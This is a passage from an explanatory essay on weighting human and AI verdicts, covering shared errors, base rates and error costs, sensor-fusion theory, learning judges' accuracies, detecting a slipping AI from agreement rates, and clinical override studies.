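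Shared errors among the humans lower the ceiling. If two humans who are each 80% accurate act as a single judge in 20% of cases, the ceiling drops to 90.3%, and at 40% it drops to 87.1%. For the fact-checkers, who were 75.1% accurate, independent errors would give a ceiling of 90.1%, above their AI's 87.7%. With the 62% sharing estimated from their majority vote, the ceiling is about 79%, so the tree would do worse than the AI alone. These figures still assume that the humans' errors are independent of the AI's. Berger and colleagues find that when the humans' decisions strongly resemble the AI's, there is no range in which the tree beats both the AI and the human majority.

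Sharing among humans seems to be normal. Berger and colleagues measured how much two judges agreed beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. By this measure, humans agreed with each other more than they agreed with the machine in five of the six datasets. When they put the measured values into their formulas, the theory predicted that the tree would beat the human majority and lose to the machine in all six datasets.

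Berger and colleagues recommend the tree mainly for work where people won't accept a decision that no human has endorsed, because at least one human always agrees with the final answer. In the running example, requiring that agreement lowers accuracy by 0.6 points compared with the AI alone.

A stricter tree would do better in that example. The AI's answer is final as soon as one human agrees with it, and is rejected only if three humans in a row disagree. The second human judges 23 cases out of 100 and the third judges 7, so the average is 1.30 human judgments per case, compared with 1.23 for the original tree. Accuracy is 96.8%, the same as when all three humans judge every case. As in the original tree, at least one human agrees with every final answer.

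Like any panel of three, the stricter tree does worse than the AI alone if the humans share errors in more than about 11% of cases. To test for this, an organisation only needs to find the correct answers for a sample of the cases in which all three humans opposed the AI. If the humans were right in more than half of those cases, the third opinion is worth having.

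## Unequal base rates, unequal costs and one-sided objections

Adding a third judge can make the weaker human's vote decisive, but a third judge isn't always necessary. So far we have assumed that yes and no are equally common, that the two kinds of error are equally bad, and that each judge is as reliable on yes-cases as on no-cases. Relaxing any of these assumptions can make the vote of a human who is 80% accurate decisive beside an AI that is 95% accurate.

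### The vote has to pass a threshold

If yes is rare, or if a false yes does a lot of damage, the evidence for yes has to be stronger before yes is the better answer. Let b be the base rate of yes, F the cost of a false yes and M the cost of a missed yes. For a given set of verdicts, yes is the better answer when

b × M × P(verdicts | yes) > (1 − b) × F × P(verdicts | no)

The left side is the expected loss from answering no, and the right side is the expected loss from answering yes. Dividing one by the other leaves the likelihood ratio of the verdicts, which has to exceed the threshold ratio (1−b)F/(bM). If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, taking logarithms gives the weighted vote from before, except that it now has to exceed a number t other than zero:

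w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, where t = ln[(1−b)F/(bM)]

With a base rate of one half and equal costs, t is 0.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984, *Theory and Decision*) gives this rule for any number of judges. It puts the base rate and the costs on the other side of the inequality, as two terms added to the vote. It defines the costs as differences, where M is how much better off the decision maker is for saying yes rather than no when the true answer is yes, and F is how much better off they are for saying no rather than yes when the true answer is no. In the earlier example of a treatment worth 30 to a Covid patient and harmful by 20 to a flu patient, M is 30 and F is 20.

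The threshold works like a third vote of weight |t|, which is always no when t is positive and always yes when t is negative. As in any group of three, the human's vote can affect the outcome when no single vote outweighs the other two, that is, when |t| lies between the difference and the sum of the two judges' weights.

### Three zones

In the running example the weights are 2.944 and 1.386, so their difference is 1.558 and their sum is 4.331. If t is between −1.558 and 1.558, the AI's vote decides the answer, whichever way the human votes. If t is between 1.558 and 4.331, the answer is yes only when both judges vote yes. Above 4.331 even two yeses are not enough, so the best policy is to say no without asking either judge. Negative thresholds mirror this, so between −4.331 and −1.558 a yes from either judge is enough.

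The limits are 4.75 and 76 when converted from logarithms back to ratios. The last column shows the limits when the two kinds of error are equally bad.

| Rule | Yes-cases caught | No-cases wrongly called yes | Best when (1−b)F/(bM) is | Best when the base rate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0% | 0% | above 76 | below 1.3% |
| Both must agree | 76% | 1% | 4.75 to 76 | 1.3% to 17.4% |
| Follow the AI | 95% | 5% | 0.21 to 4.75 | 17.4% to 82.6% |
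| Either suffices | 99% | 24% | 0.013 to 0.21 | 82.6% to 98.7% |
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | below 0.013 | above 98.7% |

The limits follow from the two middle columns, without logarithms. Moving from "both must agree" to "follow the AI" catches 19 more of every 100 yes-cases and adds 4 false yeses to every 100 no-cases. The move is worthwhile unless no-cases, weighted by the harm of getting them wrong, count for more than 19/4 = 4.75 times as much as yes-cases.

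The human's vote provides new trade-offs between the two kinds of error, one of which may suit the problem better, but it does not reduce both below the AI's rates at once. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, prove a related result for sensors that all have the same error rates. Two such sensors can't catch more true signals than one without also raising more false alarms, whereas three can. With two sensors, tossing a coin to choose between a rule that requires both to report a signal and a rule that requires only one gives exactly the error rates of a single sensor.

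Two of Nitzan and Paroush's corollaries give the limits for larger groups. Following the best judge alone is optimal only if that judge's weight exceeds the sum of the other weights plus |t|. If |t| exceeds the sum of all the weights, the decision maker should not consult the judges. When the judges are equally accurate, none of them can meet the first condition, so a pair of equals should use "both must agree" or "either suffices" whenever t is not zero and |t| is below the sum of their weights. For larger groups of equals, the same reasoning leads to supermajority rules. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best size of the majority from the group's size, its members' ability and the initial bias towards the status quo.

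### When yes is rare

Suppose an AI and a human check payments for fraud, 5% of the payments are fraudulent, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Of 10,000 payments, 500 are fraudulent and 9,500 are honest. The AI flags 475 of the fraudulent ones and 475 of the honest ones, so a payment it flags has a 50% chance of being fraudulent. The AI is 19 times as likely to flag a fraudulent payment as an honest one, which cancels the starting odds of 1:19.

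The AI's flags are now as likely to be wrong as right, so the human's vote decides the verdict. Among the 950 flagged payments, the human agrees with 380 of the correct flags and 95 of the false ones. If an accusation requires both judges to agree, the pair misses 120 frauds and accuses 95 honest customers. That is 215 errors, compared with 500 for the AI alone, and accuracy rises from 95% to 97.9%.

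| Base rate of yes | Always no | AI alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |

The human adds most at 5%, where the answer is still uncertain after the AI says yes. The pair's lead over the better of the other two policies shrinks on either side of 5% and reaches zero at 1.3% and 17.4%.

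Any judge who is better than chance has a range of base rates like this, which always includes the base rate at which the AI's yes is right half the time. A more accurate human has a wider range. For a human who is right 60% of the time, it runs from 3.4% to 7.3%. At a base rate of 5%, this human still raises accuracy to about 96%, because the AI flags 9.5% of all payments and the human judges 60% of those correctly, compared with half for the AI alone.

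*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls the two rules "diagnostic skepticism" (both must agree) and "diagnostic alertness" (either suffices). It notes that skepticism may beat the human alone when the condition is rare, and that alertness may beat the AI alone when the condition is common. The table shows that skepticism can also beat the AI alone if the condition is rare enough.

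The overlap between the judges' errors made no difference to the best rule at an even base rate, but here it matters a great deal, because the human helps by catching the AI's false flags. If the human is still 80% accurate overall but is right on only half of the cases that the AI gets wrong, the range of base rates at which the human helps narrows to between 3.1% and 12.5%. At a base rate of 5%, accuracy is 96.5% instead of 97.9%. If the human is right on fewer than about one in six of the AI's mistakes, the range disappears. For judges with these accuracies, that threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between their errors, slightly below what Shi and colleagues measured for a more evenly matched pair.

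### When one error is worse

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold moves as it does with an uneven base rate, even if yes and no are equally common. Suppose a false yes is ten times as bad as a missed yes, as someone might say of convicting an innocent person. The threshold ratio is then 10, which falls in the zone where both must say yes. In 100 cases, the AI alone produces 2.5 false yeses and 2.5 missed ones, which together are as bad as 27.5 missed yeses. Requiring agreement produces 0.5 false yeses and 12 missed ones, which are as bad as 17.

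The better rule is right less often, 87.5% of the time against 95% for the worse one. An organisation that judges its procedures by accuracy would therefore remove the human from this decision, even though the human's vote cuts the total damage by more than a third.

Rarity and cost can also cancel. Many rare conditions that people screen for, such as cancers, are dangerous to miss, so the low base rate calls for stronger evidence and the cost of a miss calls for weaker evidence. At a base rate of 5%, the best rule depends on how bad a missed yes is compared with a false one:

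| A missed yes, compared with a false yes, is | Best rule |
|---|---|
| less than a quarter as bad | Always no |
| a quarter as bad to 4 times as bad | Both must agree |
| 4 to 90 times as bad | Follow the AI |
| 90 to 1,444 times as bad | Either suffices |
| worse still | Always yes |

When missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two effects balance exactly and t returns to zero. Nitzan and Paroush treat this as a special case in which the plain weighted vote is best even though the base rates and costs are both unequal. The weaker judge may therefore have no influence even when the condition is rare. In the screening example, the human's no can overrule the AI's yes only if missing a case is less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

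### Counting the base rate twice

The formula already includes the base rate in t, so the weights must not include it too. Weights calculated from rates measured separately on yes-cases and no-cases leave out the base rate, because those rates don't depend on how common each kind of case is.

Other natural statistics do depend on the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, an auditor who checks the AI's flags will find that only half of them are correct. That 50% already accounts for the rarity of fraud, so an auditor who treats a flag as uninformative and lowers the probability to 5% counts the rarity twice. If the log-odds formula uses overall accuracy, it gives someone who never flags anything the same weight as the AI, because that person is right 95% of the time at this base rate, even though their verdicts carry no information.

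People can also count the base rate twice by demanding too much evidence. In the earlier model, where each judge has a noisy numerical reading, an 80% human working alone on these payments should say yes only on strong evidence. That human flags about 18% of the frauds and 0.5% of the honest payments, and is right 95.5% of the time. If the human stays this cautious beside the AI, and an accusation still requires both judges, the pair's accuracy drops from 97.9% to 95.8%. The AI's flag has already made up for the rarity of fraud, so a human whose vote counts only on flagged payments should start from even odds. A reviewer who takes "remember that fraud is rare" as an instruction to demand strong evidence may cancel most of the benefit of having two judges.

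### A judge who rarely objects

A strict human can be useful in a different setting, where the base rate is one half and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose the question is whether a document is acceptable, so a bad document is a no-case. The AI judges 95% of the good documents and 95% of the bad ones correctly. The human objects to 18.6% of the bad documents and 0.5% of the good ones, and otherwise stays silent.

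If silence counts as a yes, this human is right on 99.5% of the good documents and 18.6% of the bad ones, an average of 59%. A single weight based on that average would be 0.37, against the AI's 2.94, but it would hide how one-sided the human's errors are. Thomopoulos and colleagues give each sensor two weights, one for each verdict. The weight for a yes is the logarithm of how many times more often the sensor reports yes for true signals than for false ones, and the weight for a no is the logarithm of the corresponding ratio.

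An objection is 18.6/0.5 = 37 times as likely for a bad document as for a good one, so its weight is 3.62. Silence has a weight of 0.20, because the human is silent about most documents, good or bad. The AI's approval counts 19:1 for the document being good, and the human's objection counts 37:1 for it being bad, so when the two conflict, the odds are about 2:1 that the document is bad. The earlier result that the AI's yes always prevails therefore does not hold for this human.

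Of 40,000 documents, half of them bad, the AI approves 19,000 good ones and 1,000 bad ones. The human objects to 95 of the approved good documents and 186 of the approved bad ones. Rejecting every document that draws an objection therefore corrects 186 errors and introduces 95, which raises accuracy from 95% to about 95.2%.

In the model of noisy readings, this 59% objector is the same human as before, who was right 80% of the time on both kinds of case but now demands much stronger evidence before objecting. The stricter standard lowers the human's own accuracy by 21 points, but their objection now decides the pair's answer. Stated confidence conveys the same information more fully, and it raises the pair's accuracy to 95.5% because it lets the human correct the AI's false rejections too.

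The gain is small, and modest errors in the estimated rates would remove it. If the human objects to 1% of the good documents instead of 0.5%, they object to 190 of the 19,000 good documents the AI approved, and following their objections does slightly more harm than good. The same happens if the bad documents that fool the AI also tend to fool the human, so that the human objects to 9.3% of them instead of 18.6%. An organisation can test this directly by checking whether more than half of the human's objections to AI-approved documents are correct. Such objections arise in only 0.7% of cases, so it would need thousands of documents to collect enough of them.

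One-sided errors by the AI help this human less. If an AI is right 95% of the time on average, at an even base rate, and makes all its errors on no-cases, it catches every yes-case and wrongly says yes to 10% of the no-cases, so its yes has odds of 10:1. A human with odds of 4:1 in both directions still could not overrule it.

### Sensors that set their own cutoffs

Radar engineers met these questions when several sensors watched the same area and the link to the central processor was too narrow for all the raw data. Each sensor sends only a verdict, so it needs a cutoff for how strong a signal must be before it reports a target. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended classical detection theory to this situation. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, describes an example from their work in which two sensors share one cost. The cost is zero if both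 are right, 1 if one is wrong, and more than 2 if both are wrong, so the best cutoff for each sensor depends on when the other is likely to fail.

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, took the sensors as given and found the best way to combine their reports, which Tenney and Sandell had not studied. The best central rule is the one at the start of this section, which weights each verdict by the sensor's reliability and compares the total with a threshold. Hoballah and Varshney (1987), in *On the Design and Optimization of Distributed Signal Detection and Parameter Estimation*, then optimised the sensors' cutoffs and the central rule together, and found that each cutoff depends on the base rate, the costs and the behaviour of the other sensors.

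This dependence means that a human beside an AI should use the standard of evidence that suits the cases where the human's verdict counts. For payments that the AI has flagged, that is the neutral standard. When half the documents are bad, an objection counts when the AI has approved a document, and the odds are then 19:1 that the document is good. The human should therefore object only when more than 95% sure from their own reading that it is bad. In the model of noisy readings, a human who follows this standard is almost exactly the objector who catches 18.6% of the bad documents.

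Tsitsiklis warns against reading a sensor's message as its best guess at the truth, because the messages that serve the whole system best may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". The objector with 59% accuracy is an example. A manager who judged reviewers by their individual accuracy would tell this one to object more often. At the neutral standard its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its objections would no longer be worth following.

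Hoballah and Varshney consider two unequal detectors whose readings both average 1 when no target is present. When a target is present, the first detector's readings average 2 and the second's average 4. With the cutoffs chosen to suit the rule, "either suffices" is the best rule available, better than "both must agree", so the weaker detector can raise the alarm by itself. In the running example, adjusting the AI's cutoff as well as the human's barely improves accuracy, which stays near 95.3% at an even base rate.

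The pair improves more if one judge sees the other's verdict before deciding. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) proves that two detectors working in sequence do at least as well as two that report separately, because the second can always reproduce the result of reporting separately. If the human votes first and the AI raises or lowers its cutoff to allow for that vote, the pair in the running example is right 96.2% of the time.

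These results assume that the judges' readings are conditionally independent. Viswanathan and Varshney report that without this assumption, finding the best cutoffs is intractable in general, and a judge's best standard may no longer be a simple cutoff on the strength of that judge's own evidence.

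## When the judges' accuracies are uncertain or change

So far every weight has come from a known accuracy. In practice an organisation estimates accuracies from past cases, and an AI that was right 95% of the time last year may do worse after an update or when new kinds of case arrive. Doubt about the AI's accuracy does not give the human more say in a single yes-or-no decision, as long as the AI is still expected to be the more accurate of the two.

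### Doubt about the AI's accuracy

Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time in nine tenths of situations and 45% of the time in the rest, and nobody can tell which kind of situation they are in. Its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 93.6%. The human is right 80% of the time in both. (This example and the calculations based on it are invented.)

If an AI with accuracy p says yes and a human with accuracy q says no, the probability of those verdicts is p(1−q) when the true answer is yes and (1−p)q when it is no. Both expressions are linear in p, so when p is uncertain, we can use its average. With an average of 0.936 for the AI and an accuracy of 0.80 for the human, the odds in favour of the AI are 0.936 × 0.20 to 0.064 × 0.80, or about 3.7:1, so the human is still a dummy. The AI's expected accuracy would fall below 80% only if the bad situations made up more than 35% of the total.

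The human may also do worse in the bad situations, but with two judges this changes nothing. In each situation, the share of cases only the AI gets right minus the share only the human gets right equals the AI's accuracy minus the human's, so the same is true on average. This again assumes that both judges behave the same way on yes-cases and no-cases.

The accuracies should be averaged, not the log-odds weights. Averaging the AI's two weights gives 4.12, which corresponds to odds of 61:1, but its average accuracy is 0.936, so the correct odds are 0.936/0.064, or 14.6:1. The mistake makes no difference when the AI is paired with one human. But two humans who agree have odds of 16:1, so they should narrowly outvote this AI, and averaging the weights would wrongly let the AI outvote them.

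### Telling the situations apart

If people can recognise the bad situations, the human should decide in them. Accuracy then rises to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 97.1%. Possible signs of a bad situation include low confidence from the AI, a blurred scan, and a type of document the AI wasn't tested on.

Even an imperfect sign justifies following the human if it raises the chance of a bad situation above the same 35%. A warning that appears in 80% of bad situations and 5% of good ones raises the chance to 64%, and acting on it lifts accuracy to 95.5%. If the warning instead appears in 20% of good situations, the chance is only 31%, and people should ignore it.

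A disagreement between the judges is weak evidence of a bad situation. They disagree on 53% of cases in bad situations and 20.6% in good ones, so one disagreement raises the chance of a bad situation from 10% to 22%. But if a situation lasts for several cases, the evidence builds up. Suppose one scanner in ten is faulty, the AI's accuracy drops to 45% on a faulty scanner's images, and the judges have examined ten images from the same scanner. A faulty scanner produces six or more disagreements 45% of the time, and a sound one 0.7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the AI's verdicts should stand if the judges disagree on five or fewer images. If they disagree on six or more, the human's verdicts should prevail in all the disagreements, so the human's vote on one image can change the answer on the others.

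### Learning the weights from a track record

Berend and Kontorovich study a decision maker who doesn't know the judges' accuracies but has seen each judge answer some past cases. They find that no rule is best for every possible set of accuracies, and then analyse two practical rules.

One rule puts the observed share of correct answers into the log-odds formula. This works well with plenty of data but badly with little. For example, a human who has been right five times out of five gets an infinite weight and outvotes an AI that has been right 950 times out of 1,000. The other rule sets each weight to the observed share minus one half. It works with as little as one past case, but it can't take full advantage of a single excellent judge.

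The problem has a clean solution if the decision maker starts with a belief about the accuracies. *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, the published version of the same paper, describes that belief by a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which act like α right answers and β wrong ones seen before the record begins. After k right answers in m cases, the best weight is

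ln[(α + k)/(β + m − k)]

This is the log-odds of the judge's expected accuracy, as in the rule for a single decision. With α = β = 1, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the human with five right answers has odds of 6:1 and the AI has 951:51, or 18.6:1. To overtake the AI, the human would need to get 18 out of 18 right. Someone who is right 80% of the time does that about once in 55 attempts.

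The paper also simulates panels of five judges. When their accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the Beta rule was best at every sample size, and the log-odds rule needed about 60 past cases per judge to overtake the simpler rule. The authors could not calculate how often the Beta rule errs and left this as an open problem. They offer a check, computed from the judges' record alone, for when to trust the log-odds rule, but for a pair of judges with accuracies of 95% and 80%, it guarantees only an error rate below 84%, which is too weak to be useful.

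Testing two judges takes fewer cases, because the test only has to show which of them is better. In a test of ten cases, the 80% accurate human would outscore the 95% accurate AI about 7% of the time and tie with it about 17% of the time.

All of this assumes that each judge has one fixed accuracy. Suppose an AI was right on 9,500 of 10,000 cases, and after an update it is right on 160 of the next 200. Its accuracy over the full record is still 94.7%, but its accuracy since the update is 80%. After a change, the old cases should count much less than the new ones.

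### When only the ranking is known

Sometimes people know which judge is best but not how much better that judge is than the others. Nitzan and Paroush began studying this situation in 1984, and other Israeli researchers continued the work. They treat the judges' accuracies as random draws and ask how likely the best judge's weight is to exceed all the other weights combined, in which case the expert rule is optimal.

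Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, gives an exact answer for one distribution. If the log-odds weights of n judges are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, the probability is

n/2ⁿ⁻¹

The proof compares one judge's weight with the others' in turn. That judge's weight exceeds a second judge's half the time. Exponential distributions are memoryless, so when it does, the excess follows the original distribution. The excess therefore exceeds a third judge's weight half the time too, and so on through all n − 1 others. Any of the n judges could be the dominant one, which gives the factor n.

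For two judges the formula gives 100%, as it must. It gives 75% for three judges, 50% for four, 31% for five and 3.5% for nine. Equal votes are the best rule much less often, in 25% of panels of three and 1% of panels of five. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) ranks the two rules the same way under other assumptions, and finds that the gap widens as panels grow.

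Sapir also lists the probability of every possible weighted rule for five judges. The rules that ignore the weakest judge have a total probability of about 68%, or 60% if the accuracies themselves are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A weak reviewer added to a panel of unknown quality is therefore more likely than not to have no influence.

Berend and Sapir (2001) warn in *Optimality of the Expert Rule Under Partial Information* that these probabilities concern the hardest case for the expert rule, in which everybody else opposes the best judge. A low probability means that the rule should not be followed in that case, but the expert may still be right nearly all the time. The model also draws all the judges from one population, which fits a panel of doctors better than an AI surrounded by people of much lower accuracy.

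### Agreement as a check on the AI

A human whose vote never changes a single decision can still help to reveal that the AI is failing. If the judges' errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

pq + (1−p)(1−q) = 1/2 + (2p−1)(2q−1)/2

In the running example, the judges agree on 77% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 80%, they agree on 68%. The base rate doesn't affect these figures as long as each judge is equally accurate on yes-cases and no-cases.

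An organisation can detect the drop by counting how often the judges agree, without knowing the right answer to any case. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, it needs about 145 cases and should raise the alarm if the judges agree on 103 or fewer. An audit with known answers would detect the same drop in about 22 cases, so counting agreements is a much weaker test, but it needs no extra reviews where people already review cases independently.

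The number of cases depends heavily on the human's accuracy and on the size of the slip. These figures use the same standards:

| Human's accuracy | Cases needed if the AI slips from 95% to 90% | Cases needed if it slips from 95% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15,000 | 1,670 |
| 70% | 3,400 | 385 |
| 80% | 1,250 | 145 |
| 90% | 500 | 61 |

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but not yet to switch judges. The human should take over only if the AI has become less accurate than the human. If the human is steadily right 80% of the time, the AI is less accurate when their agreement rate is below 68%.

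If the AI stays at 95% accuracy and the human drops from 80% to 70%, agreement also falls to exactly 68%, so you can't tell from two judges' agreement rate which of them has changed.

People who treat their own verdicts as the truth tend to underestimate a stronger judge. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) models a judge who rates experts by how often they agree with the judge's own opinion. By that measure, the human, who is 80% accurate, would put the AI's accuracy at 77% and conclude that the AI is the weaker judge.

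An outside judge makes a milder mistake, because the measure pulls every rating towards 50% but keeps the order. This is harmless with two experts, where only the order matters, but in a larger group it can change the voting rule. Abramowitz and Mattei describe five experts with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%, where the last should decide alone. A judge who is right 60% of the time compresses the weights so much that the other four can outvote the best expert. A judge would have to be more than 96.2% accurate to avoid this. The mistake lowers the group's accuracy only from 90% to 89.8%, however.

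### Three judges and no answer key

With a third independent judge, the three agreement rates are enough to work out all three accuracies. Let A₁₂ be the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree, and define the other rates in the same way. The agreement formula gives 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁−1)(2p₂−1), so the other two judges cancel out of

(2p₁−1)² = (2A₁₂−1)(2A₁₃−1)/(2A₂₃−1)

If the AI works beside two humans who are each right 80% of the time, this is 0.54 × 0.54/0.36 = 0.81. The square root is 0.9, which gives an accuracy of 95%. The pattern of agreement also shows who has slipped:

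| | AI and human 1 | AI and human 2 | The two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77% | 77% | 68% |
| AI slips to 80% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Human 1 slips to 70% | 68% | 77% | 62% |

With 1,000 cases, the estimate of the AI's accuracy is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if the right answers are known.

The equations have a second solution in which every accuracy p becomes 1 − p, because three judges who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as three who are nearly always right. Ruling it out requires an assumption, for example that a unanimous verdict is more likely right than wrong.

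Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method, with patient records in mind. It estimates each observer's error rates without access to the true answers, and it can handle questions with more than two answers. Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, apply the same algorithm to voting records. The algorithm starts from a guess at each voter's accuracy and uses it to calculate the probability that the answer to each question is yes. It then resets each voter's accuracy to the average probability that the voter's answers were right, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

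In one example with five voters and ten questions, a majority vote got six questions right and the algorithm got all ten. In simulations with large groups whose accuracies ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, majority voting was right about 69% of the time. The algorithm reached 94% when it had 100 questions to learn from. Most of its errors came from runs that settled on the mirror solution and got every question wrong.

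Some conclusions hold even if the judges' errors aren't independent. Whenever two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If the human is known to be wrong 20% of the time and disagrees with the AI on 32% of cases, the AI must be wrong at least 12% of the time, so it can't still be 95% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses logical consistency to build an alarm for language models that grade other models' answers. It illustrates the alarm on only 25 comparisons and doesn't claim that they validate it.

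### Shared errors look like accuracy

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the judges rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, but its new mistakes tend to be ones the human makes too. If both judges are wrong on 8.5% of cases, instead of the 4% expected from independent errors, agreement stays at 77% and the check shows nothing unusual. This much overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, lower than the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between people and an AI.

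Shared errors can also distort the three-judge method. Suppose two AIs and a human are each right 80% of the time, and the AIs act as a single judge in half of the cases but all judgments are otherwise independent. The AIs then agree with each other 84% of the time and with the human 68% of the time. From these rates, the formula estimates each AI's accuracy at 91% and the human's at 72%. An organisation that set its weights this way would give the AIs too much weight relative to the human.

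Similar patterns appear in real data. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had AI models and people label the same 90 items and measured their agreement by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, three times that between the human readers. No model exceeded 0.26 with the professional human team. Because the people hardly agreed among themselves, the study can't show who was right, but estimating accuracy from agreement would have favoured the models.

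In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and several clinicians rated whether a medical AI had responded appropriately when it lacked information. On a sample of 50 items, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, rating responses as appropriate more often by 14 to 32 percentage points. The gap was smaller against the most lenient clinician, so its size depends partly on whose standard counts as correct. Adding more AI judges would not have removed a bias that they all had.

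### Cases chosen to fool the AI

Berend and Kontorovich assume that cases are drawn independently and that each judge is as accurate on future cases as on past ones. This assumption fails when someone chooses cases because the AI gets them wrong. A fraudster who finds a trick that always gets past the AI will use it repeatedly, and the AI's 95% accuracy on ordinary payments is no evidence of how well it detects the trick.

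Suppose that such tricks make up 5% of cases, that the AI is wrong on all of them, and that the human is still right 80% of the time. The AI's overall accuracy is then about 90%, so the expert rule still means following it if nobody can tell the tricks from other cases. Agreement between the judges drops only from 77% to 74%, and detecting that drop takes about 1,400 cases. By then about 70 tricks will have succeeded, and the human will have objected to about 56 of them. An organisation can find the trick sooner by counting disagreements separately for each kind of payment, provided the tricks resemble one another.

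Berend and Kontorovich contrast their model with "online" learning, in which the decision maker learns the right answer after each case and lowers the weight of every judge who got it wrong. The usual guarantee is that the decision maker will not do much worse than the best single judge over the whole sequence, even if an opponent picks the cases. Online learning requires a steady supply of right answers, and for a successful fraud those may arrive months late or never.

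## When the weaker judge has the final say

The methods so far combine the judges' verdicts by a rule. In practice, a person usually sees the AI's answer and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments on people working with AI systems, and in more than 95% of those systems a human made the final decision. The human decides case by case how much to trust the AI's answer, so no formula sets the weight of the human's own opinion.

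In the running example, the AI and the human disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the human is right in 4 of those. As shown earlier, overruling the AI in a random fraction r of the disagreements lowers accuracy by 15r percentage points, so the human can raise accuracy only by choosing well which ones to overrule.

### When overruling the AI pays

Suppose a human forms a verdict, sees an AI's answer and then makes the final decision, never changing an answer on which the two already agree. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is the more accurate of the two, the pair does better than either alone exactly when more than half of the human's overrides of the AI are correct.

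The proof only requires counting overrides. The final decision differs from the AI's answer only when the human overrules it. On a yes-or-no question, each correct override turns an AI error into a right answer, and each wrong override does the reverse. The pair therefore beats the AI if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, and since the AI beats the human, the pair then beats both. This holds for any base rate and any correlation between the judges' errors. The result concerns only accuracy, so an organisation that considers one kind of error ten times as bad as the other should compare the harm that overrides prevent with the harm they cause.

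The condition is hard to meet when the AI is much better. If the human overrules the AI in a share x of the 4 disagreements where the human is right, and in a share y of the 19 where the AI is right, accuracy is 95 + 4x − 19y. The human therefore raises accuracy only if they are more than 4.75 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. Someone who overrules the AI in half of the 4 cases and a quarter of the 19 lowers accuracy from 95% to about 92%.

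One way to choose is to overrule the AI only when very sure. In the earlier model of noisy readings, suppose the human sees the AI's bare verdict and overrules it whenever their own reading, taken alone, makes them at least so sure that it is wrong:

| The human overrules when at least | Correct overrides per 100 cases | Wrong overrides per 100 cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sure | 4.0 | 19.0 | 80.0% |
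| 80% sure | 2.5 | 4.6 | 93.0% |
| 90% sure | 1.6 | 1.5 | 95.1% |
| 95% sure | 0.9 | 0.5 | 95.5% |
| 99% sure | 0.15 | 0.02 | 95.1% |

At 90%, slightly more than half of the overrides are correct, so the pair just beats the AI. Raising the standard to 95% loses 0.7 correct overrides but prevents about 1.1 wrong ones. An organisation whose reviewers pass the test of Campagner and colleagues may therefore still gain by telling them to overrule less often. The table also assumes that the human's confidence is calibrated. A person who feels 95% sure when the evidence supports only 80% ends up at 93%.

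### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of them. The table gives the accuracies and the number of overrides. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decisions | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Share correct |
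|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 83% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 79% |

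The pair was more accurate than either member alone in the last three studies, where the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. It did not beat the AI in any of the four studies where the AI was better. The difference for inflammation is only 14 overrides out of 686, which could easily be chance. The X-ray result also needs caution because it rests on few cases, and its 288 decisions don't match the paper's description of seven orthopaedists judging 12 images.

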